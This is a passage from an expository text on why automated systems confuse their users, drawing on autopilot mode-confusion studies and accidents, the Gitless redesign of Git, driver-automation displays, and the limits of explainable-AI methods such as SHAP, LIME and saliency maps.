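Vakil and Hansman found several of the missing rules through tests in high-fidelity simulators. In one test, the aircraft was descending from 33,000 feet at 4,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate. It was due to level off at the selected altitude of 29,000 feet. As the aircraft passed 31,000 feet, the pilot turned the knob to change the selected altitude to 35,000, so the number in the window had to pass the aircraft's own altitude. The outcome depended on the aircraft and on how fast the pilot turned the knob.

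| Aircraft | Quick turn | About one click a second | Very slow turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-500 | Keeps descending | Starts to level off near 31,000 feet, then goes on descending at the rate it has at that moment | Levels off near 31,000 feet |
| Boeing 757/767 and 777 | Keeps descending | Levels off a few hundred feet below the point where it began levelling | Levels off near 31,000 feet |
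| Airbus A320 | Keeps descending | Keeps descending | Keeps descending |

A hidden timer causes the difference between the quick and slow turns. Each movement of the knob starts the timer, which runs for two seconds on the 737, and the autopilot cannot begin to level off until it runs out. Vakil and Hansman think its purpose is to keep the aircraft from trying to level off at every altitude that passes through the window. During a quick turn, the selected altitude passes the aircraft's own altitude while the timer is running. When the knob stops, the target is above the aircraft, and the descent continues because no altitude is set below to stop it. During a very slow turn, a setting close to 31,000 feet stays in the window until the timer runs out, and the autopilot levels off there.

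Explaining the middle column takes a second rule. Here the Boeings have begun to level off when the next click changes the target. On the 737, this cancels the levelling-off and returns the aircraft to vertical speed mode. The 757, 767 and 777 level off as if the target had not changed. The A320 never began to level off in this test, though Vakil and Hansman suspected that it could behave like the 737.

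The results changed again when the aircraft was descending in flight level change mode. After a quick turn of the altitude knob, the 737 immediately added power to climb to 35,000 feet, and the other Boeings did so after a pause. The A320 switched itself to vertical speed mode and continued down at 3,200 feet per minute. So on the Boeings, the rule that the aircraft heads for the altitude in the window held in one descent mode but not in another.

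Air traffic controllers seldom ask for a change like this, and it would usually be harmless. But the same kind of timer contributed to injuries on an MD-11 near Westerly, Rhode Island, in July 1996. As the autopilot was levelling off after a descent, the first officer moved the wheel that sets the rate of descent seven times. Each movement suspended the levelling-off for two seconds, and the aircraft went through its assigned altitude. The captain pulled up steeply by hand, and four people were hurt, one seriously. Investigators found that the airline's training staff had not known about the delay and that the manufacturer's training material did not cover it.

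An invisible timer is a presentation fault, even if its effects are baffling. Like the hidden altitude in Degani and Heymann's autopilot, it could have its own indicator, and for the MD-11 crew a small light and a sentence in the manual might well have been enough. The knob is harder to fix because its effect depends on how fast the pilot turns it, and no indicator can show the result before the pilot's hand has moved. A display of the predicted flight path, such as the vertical display that Vakil and Hansman designed, could help a pilot catch a bad result but not foresee it. It would help more to change the machine so that a new altitude took effect only when the pilot pressed a button to confirm it. The speed of the turn would then no longer matter.

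### The autothrottle on Asiana 214

The crash of Asiana flight 214 led to a dispute over whether the design, the documents or the crew was at fault. At about 1,600 feet, the aircraft began an unwanted climb towards 3,000 feet, the altitude the crew had set in case they had to abandon the landing. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, the autothrottle went into HOLD and stopped controlling airspeed when the pilot pulled the thrust levers to idle. The aircraft slowed to 103 knots, FlightGlobal reported.

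The crew had another chance to restore speed control but did not know it. The flight director shows steering guidance on the pilots' displays, and each pilot has a switch for it. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that having both switches off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to controlling airspeed. The airline's procedure for visual approaches was to turn both off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on, but on this approach the two were never off together. Whether the autothrottle would protect the aircraft's speed therefore depended on the last autopilot mode, what the pilot had done with the levers, and two switches for a different system.

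The NTSB treated the crew's errors as the main cause and the automation's complexity and poor description as a contributing factor. Global News' *NTSB* still called the criticism of Boeing's autothrottle an unusual step for the board. The airline went further, arguing that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed even after the pilot put it in HOLD (GBH, 2014).

Others blamed the crew. The NTSB's Christopher Hart said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems [that] they did not fully understand". AirlineReporter notes that 777 pilots already called the sequence the "FLCH trap" (FLCH stands for flight level change). A reader commenting on that article called the crew incompetent and argued that 777s would crash regularly if properly trained people could not manage them. But Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the NTSB found the pilots' certification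 and qualifications were not factors in the accident.

The commenter's argument is good against the idea that the 777 is too complex for its pilots in general. It is weaker as a defence of this one function, which could cause no trouble on almost every flight and still mislead a tired crew on a badly flown approach. The basic rule is short enough to teach in a manual: closing the thrust levers by hand in flight level change stops the autothrottle from controlling speed. To that extent the fault was in how the function was explained, and the NTSB recommended better training and a clearer manual. It also recommended a low-speed warning suited to the phase of flight, which would help a crew that had forgotten the rule or never learned it. The redesign Asiana wanted would have made the pilots' simpler belief true, leaving less to explain.

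### Confusing concepts in Git

Git, the most widely used program for recording successive versions of software, has a similar reputation among programmers. Its users save a set of changes as a "commit" and keep separate lines of work on "branches". Many of them memorise a few commands without fully understanding what they do. In *Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git* (2016), Perez De Rosso and Jackson asked whether this complexity is necessary for Git's power or a flaw in its design. They examined Git's concepts, meaning the things a person must understand to use the program, rather than the quirks of its command names. In their view, a good concept serves exactly one purpose and does not interfere with other concepts.

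Perez De Rosso and Jackson think one concept that breaks these rules is the staging area, a holding area between the user's files and the permanent record. A user who adds a file to the staging area, edits it again and then commits will save the older version, because Git copied the file when the user added it. They built an alternative called Gitless, which keeps much of Git's functionality but changes several concepts.

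| What happens to the user | Cause in Git | Change in Gitless |
|---|---|---|
| A commit leaves out the latest edits to a file | The staging area holds an earlier copy | No staging area |
| Unfinished work blocks a switch to another branch or follows the user there | All branches share one set of working files | Each branch keeps its own working files |
| New commits belong to no branch and are easy to lose | The user's position can detach from every branch | The user is always on a branch |
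| Git keeps tracking a file that the user has told it to ignore | Files already in the record need a different command | One way to ignore any file |
| Frequent saving leaves an untidy history | A commit serves both as a backup and as a group of related changes | None |

To check that other people had these problems too, they went through about 2,400 popular questions about Git on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. In 41 of them, the person asking had clearly run into a problem on their list. That is a small share, but many of the 41 had been viewed more than 100,000 times, and one, on how to add an empty folder, more than 430,000 times.

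After a three-minute introduction to Gitless, eleven Git users then did the same six tasks with each program, on different days. More of them succeeded with Gitless than with Git on five of the tasks. The largest gain came when they had to leave a half-finished merge, fix a bug on another branch and come back. Six managed this with Git and ten with Gitless, and they were also significantly faster with Gitless. On the remaining task, seven succeeded with Gitless and ten with Git. Four people created a new branch in Gitless but kept working on the old one, probably because a common Git command both creates a branch and switches to it, while the Gitless command they used only creates it. Gitless had introduced a new surprise while removing old ones, as Rushby's repairs to the autopilot did.

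Participants found Gitless less frustrating than Git, rating it 2.9 on average against 4.7 on a seven-point scale, but they found the two almost equally confusing, at 3.7 and 3.8. Perez De Rosso and Jackson attribute the similar confusion ratings to unfamiliarity, which is plausible after a three-minute introduction. Even so, the study did not show that users felt they understood Gitless better. The sample was also tiny and came from one university laboratory's mailing list, and the tasks targeted the problems that Gitless was meant to solve.

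The experiment also lacked a group that received a better explanation of Git. Most of the problems in the table can be explained in a sentence or two, so each one alone looks like a presentation fault. The argument that Git's difficulty is structural depends on how many problems there are and how they interact. To test it, researchers would have to compare Gitless with Git accompanied by the best possible short manual. The study also did not compare Gitless with other projects that have tried to make Git easier through clearer terms and graphical interfaces without changing its concepts. According to MIT CSAIL's *Gitless* page, the project is no longer active.

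### Learning when a model fails

A learned model's mistakes may follow a pattern that users can learn, even though the model has no modes for an analyst to count. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) was an early study of this. It uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong, and examines two properties of that boundary. The first is how simple it is to describe. A model that misreads chest X-rays whenever they come from a portable scanner has a simple boundary. The second is randomness. If the model misreads only some of the portable images, and the doctor can see nothing that separates those from the rest, its errors are partly random from the doctor's point of view.

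In one experiment, online workers judged whether objects on a simulated production line were defective, with advice from an AI system. They earned a small reward for accepting correct advice and lost more for accepting wrong advice, so they had a reason to learn when the system failed. After each decision, they found out whether the advice had been right. They did better when a few visible features were enough to describe the system's errors, and when the system erred every time those features appeared. A slightly more accurate model may therefore be worse to work with if its errors are harder to anticipate.

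The task was much easier for users than most real work. The researchers had designed the errors themselves, the objects had only a few features, and feedback was immediate. A doctor may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong, and the feature that caused the model's error may be invisible to humans. Still, the experiment suggests how the two kinds of fault apply to learned models. If the boundary is simple and users can see the relevant features, a one-line warning on the screen can describe it, and leaving out that warning is a presentation fault. If the errors are scattered, an accurate label can give little more than their overall rate. Users who need to know which answers to distrust would then need a different model, or one that gives no answer in the cases it handles badly.

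### What experience teaches and what it does not

The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study learned from repeated mistakes, and users of conventional software do too. All 11 participants in the Gitless study used Git regularly, and only one of them mistakenly committed an outdated copy of a file. Perez De Rosso and Jackson had expected more to do so, and concluded that the others had probably met the problem before. When the researchers discussed their work with colleagues, experts who knew Git's intricacies often denied that its design was flawed, while occasional users thought the flaws were too obvious to need a paper. Some of the study's participants liked Gitless but did not want to give up the staging area.

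The same behaviour can be too complex for one group of users and manageable for another. Whether a fault is structural depends on who has to apply the explanation and under what conditions, so a manufacturer cannot rule out a structural fault by pointing to its most experienced customers. Even experienced people remember the exceptions they meet often and forget the rare ones, as in Javaux's model of pilots' knowledge.

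Pilots have their own ways of coping with this. Vakil and Hansman learned from conversations with pilots that some avoid vertical navigation altogether, while others always press the same buttons in the same order because they know what the result will be. Airlines do something similar when they write procedures. Crews of some MD-80s learned to re-arm the altitude after every change in the rate of climb, to avoid the kind of surprise that Rushby analysed, and some airlines have barred their pilots from using whole sections of the autopilot. These habits and rules confine pilots to a part of the system that a short explanation can describe accurately. But they also deprive pilots of some useful functions and of practice with the rest of the system, parts of which can still engage by themselves.

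Parts of the system that engage by themselves can surprise crews who are following procedure. In 1994, an Airbus A310 approaching Orly airport in Paris pitched up steeply. As the procedure required, the crew had already set the altitude for a missed approach, which was above them. When they lowered the flaps at too high a speed, the autopilot's overspeed protection took over and began a climb towards that altitude. Pilots who later met the same situation in one of Vakil and Hansman's experiments had expected the aircraft to keep descending, but more slowly. The engineers' rule was that the protection always flies towards the selected altitude, and several other Airbus types follow it too. One sentence in the manual could have taught pilots this rule. Airbus responded with a bulletin telling them to observe the flap speed limits carefully.

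## What better displays and training have corrected

Training is cheaper to change than a cockpit display, so airlines usually change training first. Feary and colleagues tested how much an extra lesson helps pilots, and whether adding a better display helps them understand more.

### Two descents that looked alike

The experiment used the MD-11, whose fully automatic vertical navigation mode is called PROF, short for "profile". Of the 203 Federal Express pilots who answered a survey, 64% had at least occasionally seen the aircraft slow down too early in a descent or approach, and 58% had seen altitude error messages they could not explain. Fewer than a quarter thought their training covered PROF adequately.

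In PROF, the MD-11's flight computer applied 289 rules to choose the aircraft's targets and how to reach them. Pilots saw only part of the result. A strip on the main display showed the target speed, the target altitude and the control modes, which indicated whether the autopilot was holding speed with the nose or with the engines. PITCH and IDLE together, for example, meant that the engines were idling and the autopilot was raising or lowering the nose to hold the speed. The same combination appeared for more than three different behaviours.

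| Behaviour | What the aircraft is doing | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late descent | It started down late, so it descends fast to get back to its ideal path | 355 PITCH / NAV1 / IDLE 14000 | 355 / NAV1 / LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| Descent overspeed | The calculated path was too steep, so it holds its speed and waits for the path to flatten out | 340 PITCH / NAV1 / IDLE 14000 | 340 / NAV1 / DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

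The first number is the target speed in knots and the last is the target altitude in feet. On the normal display, the two behaviours differed only by 15 knots in target speed. A pilot who didn't know what the higher number meant would see the aircraft sometimes descend fast for no apparent reason. The pilot might also overlook a warning that the aircraft was in a late descent and so more likely to miss the next altitude restriction.

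The new display showed the name of the autopilot's behaviour, chosen from a list of eight, instead of its control modes. The autopilot's rules stayed the same. The flight computer had always distinguished a late descent from an overspeed, so the fault was in how the old display presented them.

### The MD-11 experiment

Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle in three groups of nine. The first group used the normal display and had no extra training. The second used the normal display too, but the evening before, they took a laptop lesson of up to two hours that taught them to infer the aircraft's behaviour from the control modes. The third took the same lesson, illustrated with the new display, and flew with that display.

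The researchers stopped the simulator eight times, leaving the displays on. Each time, the pilots used paper slide rules to build the annunciation they expected to see next. They also answered written questions about what the aircraft was doing, what it would do next, and where its speed and altitude targets came from.

| Share of correct answers | Normal display | Normal display and training | New display and training |
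|---|---|---|---|
| Next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Next situation | 61% | 77% | 83% |

Some of the published percentages need correcting. The paper's text says the untrained pilots scored 79% on questions about the next situation, but the scores in its appendix work out to 61%. The percentages for the current situation were calculated over eight stops, although the pilots answered those questions at only seven. Dividing by seven raises them to 74%, 80% and 92% and leaves the order of the groups unchanged.

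The pilots with the new display did significantly better than the untrained pilots on all three measures. The trained pilots with the normal display also scored higher than the untrained ones, but the researchers could not rule out chance. The differences in predicting the annunciation were modest. Pilots got an average of 29 of the 32 entries right with the new display, about 28 with training alone and about 25 with neither.

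The new display also made the test easier. Its users chose one behaviour name where the others had to choose two control modes, and the researchers counted that choice twice. The written questions used the same behaviour names as the new display, so when asked about the current behaviour, its users could read the answer off the screen. They got that question right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for the trained pilots and 68% for the untrained (again dividing by seven).

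The new display lost nearly all its advantage over training when pilots were asked what the aircraft would do next, which the screen did not yet show. Pilots using the new display scored 78%, trained pilots 75% and untrained pilots 60%, and these differences were not statistically significant. A good label probably helps most with recognising what the aircraft is doing now, but pilots still need to know something about the rules to predict what it will do next.

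Feary and colleagues concluded that pilots need both the training and the display. Their experiment can't establish this, because no group used the new display without training. Pilots may understand the label "late descent" on their own, in which case the training added little, or the label may mean nothing to a pilot who has never heard of the ideal path.

The groups also differed in experience. The pilots with the new display had flown the MD-11 for 604 hours on average, compared with 1,022 for the trained group and 1,672 for the untrained group. The researchers suggest that the new display would have done even better with equally experienced pilots. But Mauro and colleagues found that flight hours did not predict how well pilots could explain automation, so having fewer hours may have been only a small disadvantage. Newer pilots may also have had fewer habits to unlearn.

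Most of the pilots who tried the new display wanted it on their aircraft. But simplifying the display had removed the control modes, which pilots used, and several missed them. One pointed out that holding speed with the nose can cause the tail to strike the runway, so pilots need to know when the autopilot is doing it. The researchers replied that they could easily restore this information.

### A side view of the flight

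A label describes what the aircraft is doing now, but many surprises involve what it will do several miles ahead, like the missed altitude restriction that few of Mauro and colleagues' pilots could explain. Vakil and Hansman designed a display that shows the predicted flight path from the side, as a green line extending from the aircraft on a plot of altitude against distance. The top of the screen names the current mode and the modes that should follow, each above the point where it will begin. If the green line passes above a restriction, the aircraft is going to miss it.

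Eight airline pilots tested the display in a simple simulator. A researcher flew while the pilot monitored the instruments and did an unrelated task. When something seemed wrong with the automation, the pilot pressed a button and said what it was. The researchers measured how soon the pilots reacted or, in two of the seven scenarios, how far the aircraft had strayed from its altitude. After each scenario, the pilots answered questions about the cause and consequences of the event, and the researchers rated their understanding.

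| What went wrong | Difference with the display | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| A climb was too steep, and low-speed protection took over | Noticed 61 seconds sooner | 95% |
| A descent was too steep, and overspeed protection took over | Noticed 40 seconds sooner | 95% |
| The glide slope transmitter failed, and the autopilot headed for a point short of the runway | Noticed 17 seconds sooner | 80% |
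| Wind made the autopilot leave its path to hold its speed | Noticed 5 seconds sooner | Not significant |
| The autopilot failed to level off | Strayed 46 feet less | Not significant |
| The researcher skipped an altitude on the approach | Strayed 117 feet more | Not significant |
| Lowering the flaps too early triggered a climb, as at Orly | Noticed 1 second later | Not significant |

Across all the scenarios, the pilots understood the events better with the display, and the result was significant at the 90% level. If the display had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance up to one time in ten, which is a weaker standard than the usual one in twenty. The two results at the 95% level, which are more convincing, came from the scenarios in which the green line let pilots foresee the problem, and some pilots could also say how far past the restriction the aircraft would reach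 its altitude.

The display helped least when another instrument already gave the information. When the autopilot failed to level off, pilots were watching the altimeter. When the researcher skipped an altitude, they saw him dial in the wrong number. In the repeat of the Orly incident, they saw the nose rise on the main display and reacted at once, then looked at the side view to work out why. All eight pilots still rated the new display as valuable, and they tended to rate it above the existing instruments even for monitoring altitude, where the measurements showed no clear gain. Vakil and Hansman acknowledge that the pilots were volunteers who may have liked new technology.

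The result of the wind scenario is harder to explain. Only one pilot appeared to use the green line, although it gave the same kind of warning as in the two most successful cases. Vakil and Hansman suspected that the others had too little experience with vertical navigation. If so, the display couldn't make up for their missing knowledge. The pilots in this experiment were also expecting something to go wrong, unlike a crew at the end of an uneventful flight.

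### An extra screen for an unchanged autopilot

Two decades later, Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, wrote that researchers had known the flaws of the autopilot interface for more than thirty years, and that a handful of redesigns had succeeded in reducing pilots' confusion and errors. The newest airliners still had much the same interface. He gives economic reasons for this:

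- Manufacturers want new aircraft to share a type rating with older ones. A type rating is a pilot's qualification to fly a particular kind of aircraft, and a shared one lets an airline move its pilots between versions without a full new course.
- A novel interface may be harder to certify, which puts an expensive project at risk.
- Airlines would have to pay to train their pilots on it.

None of these reasons concerns whether the better designs work. A fault may therefore last for decades even if a new display could correct it, so its persistence doesn't show that it is structural.

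Mumaw proposes an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that airlines could add to existing aircraft without changing the autopilot or its controls. The screen uses simple graphics, with views from above and from the side, to show what the autopilot is doing and will do next. Pilots would not have to learn a new way of flying the aircraft, which should reduce the training cost and make it easier to keep a shared type rating. The screen would still need approval.

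Mumaw carried out an initial evaluation with NASA funding. According to *Integrating Rigorous Qualitative Methods into the Design and Evaluation of Safety-Critical Systems*, by Dubus, Brock and Mackay, Mumaw measured how long pilots took to make their first response and asked them to rate their workload, their awareness of the situation and the usability of the display. Only the response time is independent of the pilots' opinions, and the pilots in Vakil and Hansman's study had praised the display they tried even for tasks where it made no measurable difference.

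NASA has tested similar ideas. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, used eye tracking, flight data and pilots' comments to compare a display called "Automation Does What?" with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787. The system in *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* calculates the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the current state of the automation and what it is set to do, so it can account for mode changes that pilots would otherwise have to work out from several instruments.

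A new design can also make things worse. Dubus and colleagues describe a touch screen from 2017 on which pilots selected targets and engaged autopilot modes. Its designers tested an early version in a simulator, redesigned it heavily and tested it again. The touch screen did not significantly improve on the conventional autopilot in their main measures, and pilots' answers after the experiment indicated that they were less aware of the situation when using it.

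Better feedback may matter most when pilots are busy and have the least time to interpret codes such as PITCH and IDLE. Researchers at the University of Bath built a simulated cockpit from personal computers and added information about the autopilot to the main display. FlightGlobal's *Autopilot PFD cues 'reduce errors'* reports that the added information made mistakes less likely under high workload.

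### What an explanation should include

Outside aviation, researchers have tested which questions an explanation should answer. *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) studied systems that act on sensor data without waiting for a command. Suppose a phone silences itself because its owner is in a meeting. A "why" explanation gives the conditions that led to this, such as the time and place. A "why not" explanation gives the reason the phone didn't do something else, such as ring.

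More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then took a test on how the system worked. "Why" explanations improved their understanding and trust. People who received "why not" explanations understood less, though they still performed adequately. This is a little unexpected, because "why didn't the plane level off?" is just what a surprised pilot wants to know. The answer may explain one event without teaching the rule behind it.

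In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness and completeness. Soundness was how truthfully the explanation described the system, which is close to faithfulness, and completeness was how much of the system it covered. More complete explanations gave people better mental models, and people found them more worth the effort of reading. People found very unsound explanations mentally demanding and stopped trusting them.

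In these terms, PITCH and IDLE is a sound but incomplete explanation. It describes the controls accurately but leaves out what the aircraft is trying to do. The study also suggests that the shortest explanation may not be the easiest to use. But it included only 17 people, and a pilot in a steep descent can't read at leisure like someone choosing songs. The extra detail may therefore have to go into training, while the display gives only the result.

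### Telling drivers what their job is

Partly automated cars create a similar problem for people with far less training. One car may have several systems, each with different duties for the driver. In *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) tested whether better names and short reminders help. They showed videos of dashboard displays for seven systems to 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute, none from its automotive engineering division.

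One group saw names modelled on existing marketing, such as "Ultimate Pilot". The other saw descriptive names, such as "Automated Mode", with a reminder of the driver's duties for most systems. The reminder for a system that steers by itself but needs constant supervision was "Please supervise and correct".

The group with descriptive names and reminders correctly identified their own role 73% of the time, against 50% for the other group, and who was responsible for driving 68% of the time, against 53%. The difference was especially large for the system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they remain responsible for the car. It is easy to assume that a car doesn't need a driver if it lets people take their hands off the wheel.

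Everyone had first read the institute's account of the roles a person can have in such a car, but the group given marketing names still got half of the questions about their role wrong. They had the general knowledge but couldn't tell how it applied to "Premium Cruise" or "Ultimate Pilot". The MD-11 pilots needed a two-hour lesson to make a similar link between the codes on their display and the aircraft's behaviour.

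Much confusion remained with the better display. Only six of 19 people could put the descriptive names in order from least to most automated, though nobody in the other group could. Both groups had trouble with the system that drives entirely by itself and lets the person sleep. They also did about equally badly when asked which activities each system allowed, such as watching a film (53% and 44%). The names and reminders changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also tested what people understood from videos, not what they would do on the road. Czupi and Shi designed it as a preliminary test for a study with real driving.

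### What the successful displays leave in place

The displays that helped most gave users a result they would otherwise have had to work out. The MD-11's computer had already selected a late descent, and the new display showed it. Vakil and Hansman's green line showed pilots whether a climb or descent would meet its restriction, so they didn't have to estimate. The reminders in the car stated what the driver had to do, so drivers didn't have to infer it from the system's technical abilities. Each display corrected a fault in how information was presented, and could do so because a short, accurate answer was available.

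The rules that produce the answer are as complicated as before. At the last stop of the MD-11 flight, only four of the nine pilots with the new display could name the aircraft's next behaviour, compared with one in each of the other groups. Feary and colleagues had asked pilots to stay in PROF as long as possible, and left for later research the mixed modes, in which the pilot sets some targets and the computer sets others, which they considered more troublesome. Eight names were enough for fully automatic flight, but nobody had shown that a similarly short list would cover the mixed modes.

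A predicted path is also accurate only until someone changes the control settings, so even the side view could not show pilots in advance what turning the altitude knob on the Boeings would do.

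## How explanations of learned models are made, and where they misdescribe the model

Learned models seldom contain a ready-made label like the MD-11's "late descent". When a bank's model refuses a loan, it turns the applicant's details into a score through a long series of calculations, and someone has to run a further calculation to get a reason. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes what decision-makers want to know: why one input seems to matter more than another, how the prediction would change after a feasible intervention, and whether they can trust the data. No single method answers all of these questions, and some methods answer a question that is similar to the user's but not the same.

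| Explanation | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate (LIME) | One case, and the model's outputs for slightly altered copies of it | A weight for each input | Which inputs would move the output if they changed a little? |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | One case and a baseline to compare it with | A share of the output for each input | How much of the difference from the baseline belongs to each input? |
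| Heat map | An image and the label to explain | A coloured overlay on the image | Which parts of the image affected this label? |
| Counterfactual | One case and the decision on it | A similar case with the opposite decision | What would have had to be different? |
| Written reasoning | A question to a language model | Text that leads up to the answer | What steps led to this answer? |

### How the methods work

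Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a single output. LIME does this with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the complicated model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights in the formula are the explanation. A weight of zero for income suggests that a slightly different income would not have changed the model's output.

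Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. It compares the case with a baseline, often the training data. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the value for input j as

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

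where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group J of the other inputs, including the empty group. The term v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. In effect, the formula switches the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual values, in every possible order. The Shapley value of j is the average change in the output when j's turn comes.

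A heat map applies attribution to an image, where the inputs are pixels or small regions. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the score for a label would change if that pixel changed slightly. This can expose a model that relies on the wrong part of the picture, and the map is easy to interpret when the highlighted part is a printed word. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray model was picking up the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images.

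A program makes a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to a case that would reverse the decision. Rudin's example is a refused applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Applicants can act on this, but not on a list of weights. However, which change is smallest depends on how the program compares $1,000 of debt with, say, a year of employment. A change that is easy for one applicant may also be impossible for another.

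### Two models with the same Shapley values

Suppose two banks score applicants on two inputs. The input x1 is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, and x2 is 1 if the applicant has no unpaid debts; otherwise each is 0. One bank multiplies the inputs, f = x1·x2, so only applicants with a steady income and no unpaid debts score above 0. The other bank averages them, g = (x1 + x2)/2. The baseline is an applicant for whom both inputs are 0.

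| Applicant | Score from f | Score from g |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income only (1,0) | 0 | ½ |
| No unpaid debts only (0,1) | 0 | ½ |
| Both (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

An applicant with both asks for an explanation. With two inputs, there are only two orders to average over. For f, the income adds 0 when switched on first and 1 when switched on second, so its Shapley value is ½. For g, it adds ½ in either order, so its value is also ½. The debts get ½ at both banks too, so the two explanations are identical.

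If the applicant loses the steady income, the score drops to 0 at the first bank and to ½ at the second. The applicant could not have predicted this difference from the Shapley values. They correctly show that each input contributed equally to the difference from the baseline, but not what happens if the applicant loses their job, although a user could easily read "income: ½" that way. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case, also gives ½ for each input at both banks.

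Other methods do distinguish the two banks. The gradient at (1,1) is 1 for each input of f and ½ for each input of g, which correctly predicts the drop in each bank's score. Counterfactuals also work if the banks approve everyone who scores at least 0.4. The first bank would have refused the applicant if either fact were missing, and the second only if both were. But the gradient predicts the drops correctly only because each score changes in a straight line as one input changes. If a bank refuses everyone with a credit rating below 600, the gradient for an applicant at 650 is zero, which suggests that the rating does not matter, even though the same applicant would be refused at 590.

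### Impossibility theorems

Two properties help make Shapley values attractive. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have got on its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that users of any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing when they use its scores to predict how the model would behave if an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and a new formula would have to give up at least one of them to do better.

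The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. An all-black image or one distant training example is enough to meet the baseline condition. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and to continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

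When a model has a single input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the model's behaviour far from the case can change that average, and therefore the score, while its behaviour near the case stays exactly the same. So a model whose output rises with the input near the case can have any score, and so can one whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this also holds for models with many inputs. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to judge whether raising a credit rating would raise or lower the output. The rule's worst-case success rates on models where the output would rise and on models where it would fall add up to at most 100%, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

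Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. In general, a Shapley value near zero doesn't imply that a criterion has no effect.

A worst case may be rare, so they also tested real networks. They used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, then established the right answers by changing inputs and observing the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on the images.

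The theorem still leaves several ways to learn how a model behaves. Standard methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. Users can also skip attribution and query the model directly, which, like Vakil and Hansman's green line, shows them the outcome itself. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of real effects. That is a lot of queries for one question, but a computer can run them.

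Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left possible. For decision trees of unlimited depth, Shapley values rule out no such pattern, however many other cases the user considers. The same is true of most "anchors", which are rules such as "applicants with this income and no defaults are approved 95% of the time". Both become informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow.

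Two kinds of explanation hold up better on complicated models. If an anchor is right 100% of the time, the user knows the decision for every case in a whole region. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest one, the user knows that every nearer case gets the same decision, though the search programs in use don't give that guarantee. Günther and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a model has useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and they proved one version of this for tabular data. For a learned model, the conjecture comes close to defining a structural fault. It also suggests a partial remedy, since a bank that told applicants how sharply its scores can change would make its other explanations more informative.

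### Testing heat maps on a scrambled model

Doctors can't easily tell whether a heat map is faithful, because a map that follows the outline of a lung looks sensible whatever the model did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks. The first is to replace the model's trained settings with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and make the map again. This erases what the model learned, so if the map hardly changes, it can't have been showing what was learned. The second is to compare maps from a model trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

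Some saliency methods did badly when tested on models with scrambled layers or random training labels. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), one method's map still shows the outline of a bird after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers. Another method, which multiplies the gradient by the image, still shows a handwritten 3 for a model trained on random labels. Multiplying by the image copies the picture into the map, so a recognisable digit is weak evidence of what the model learned.

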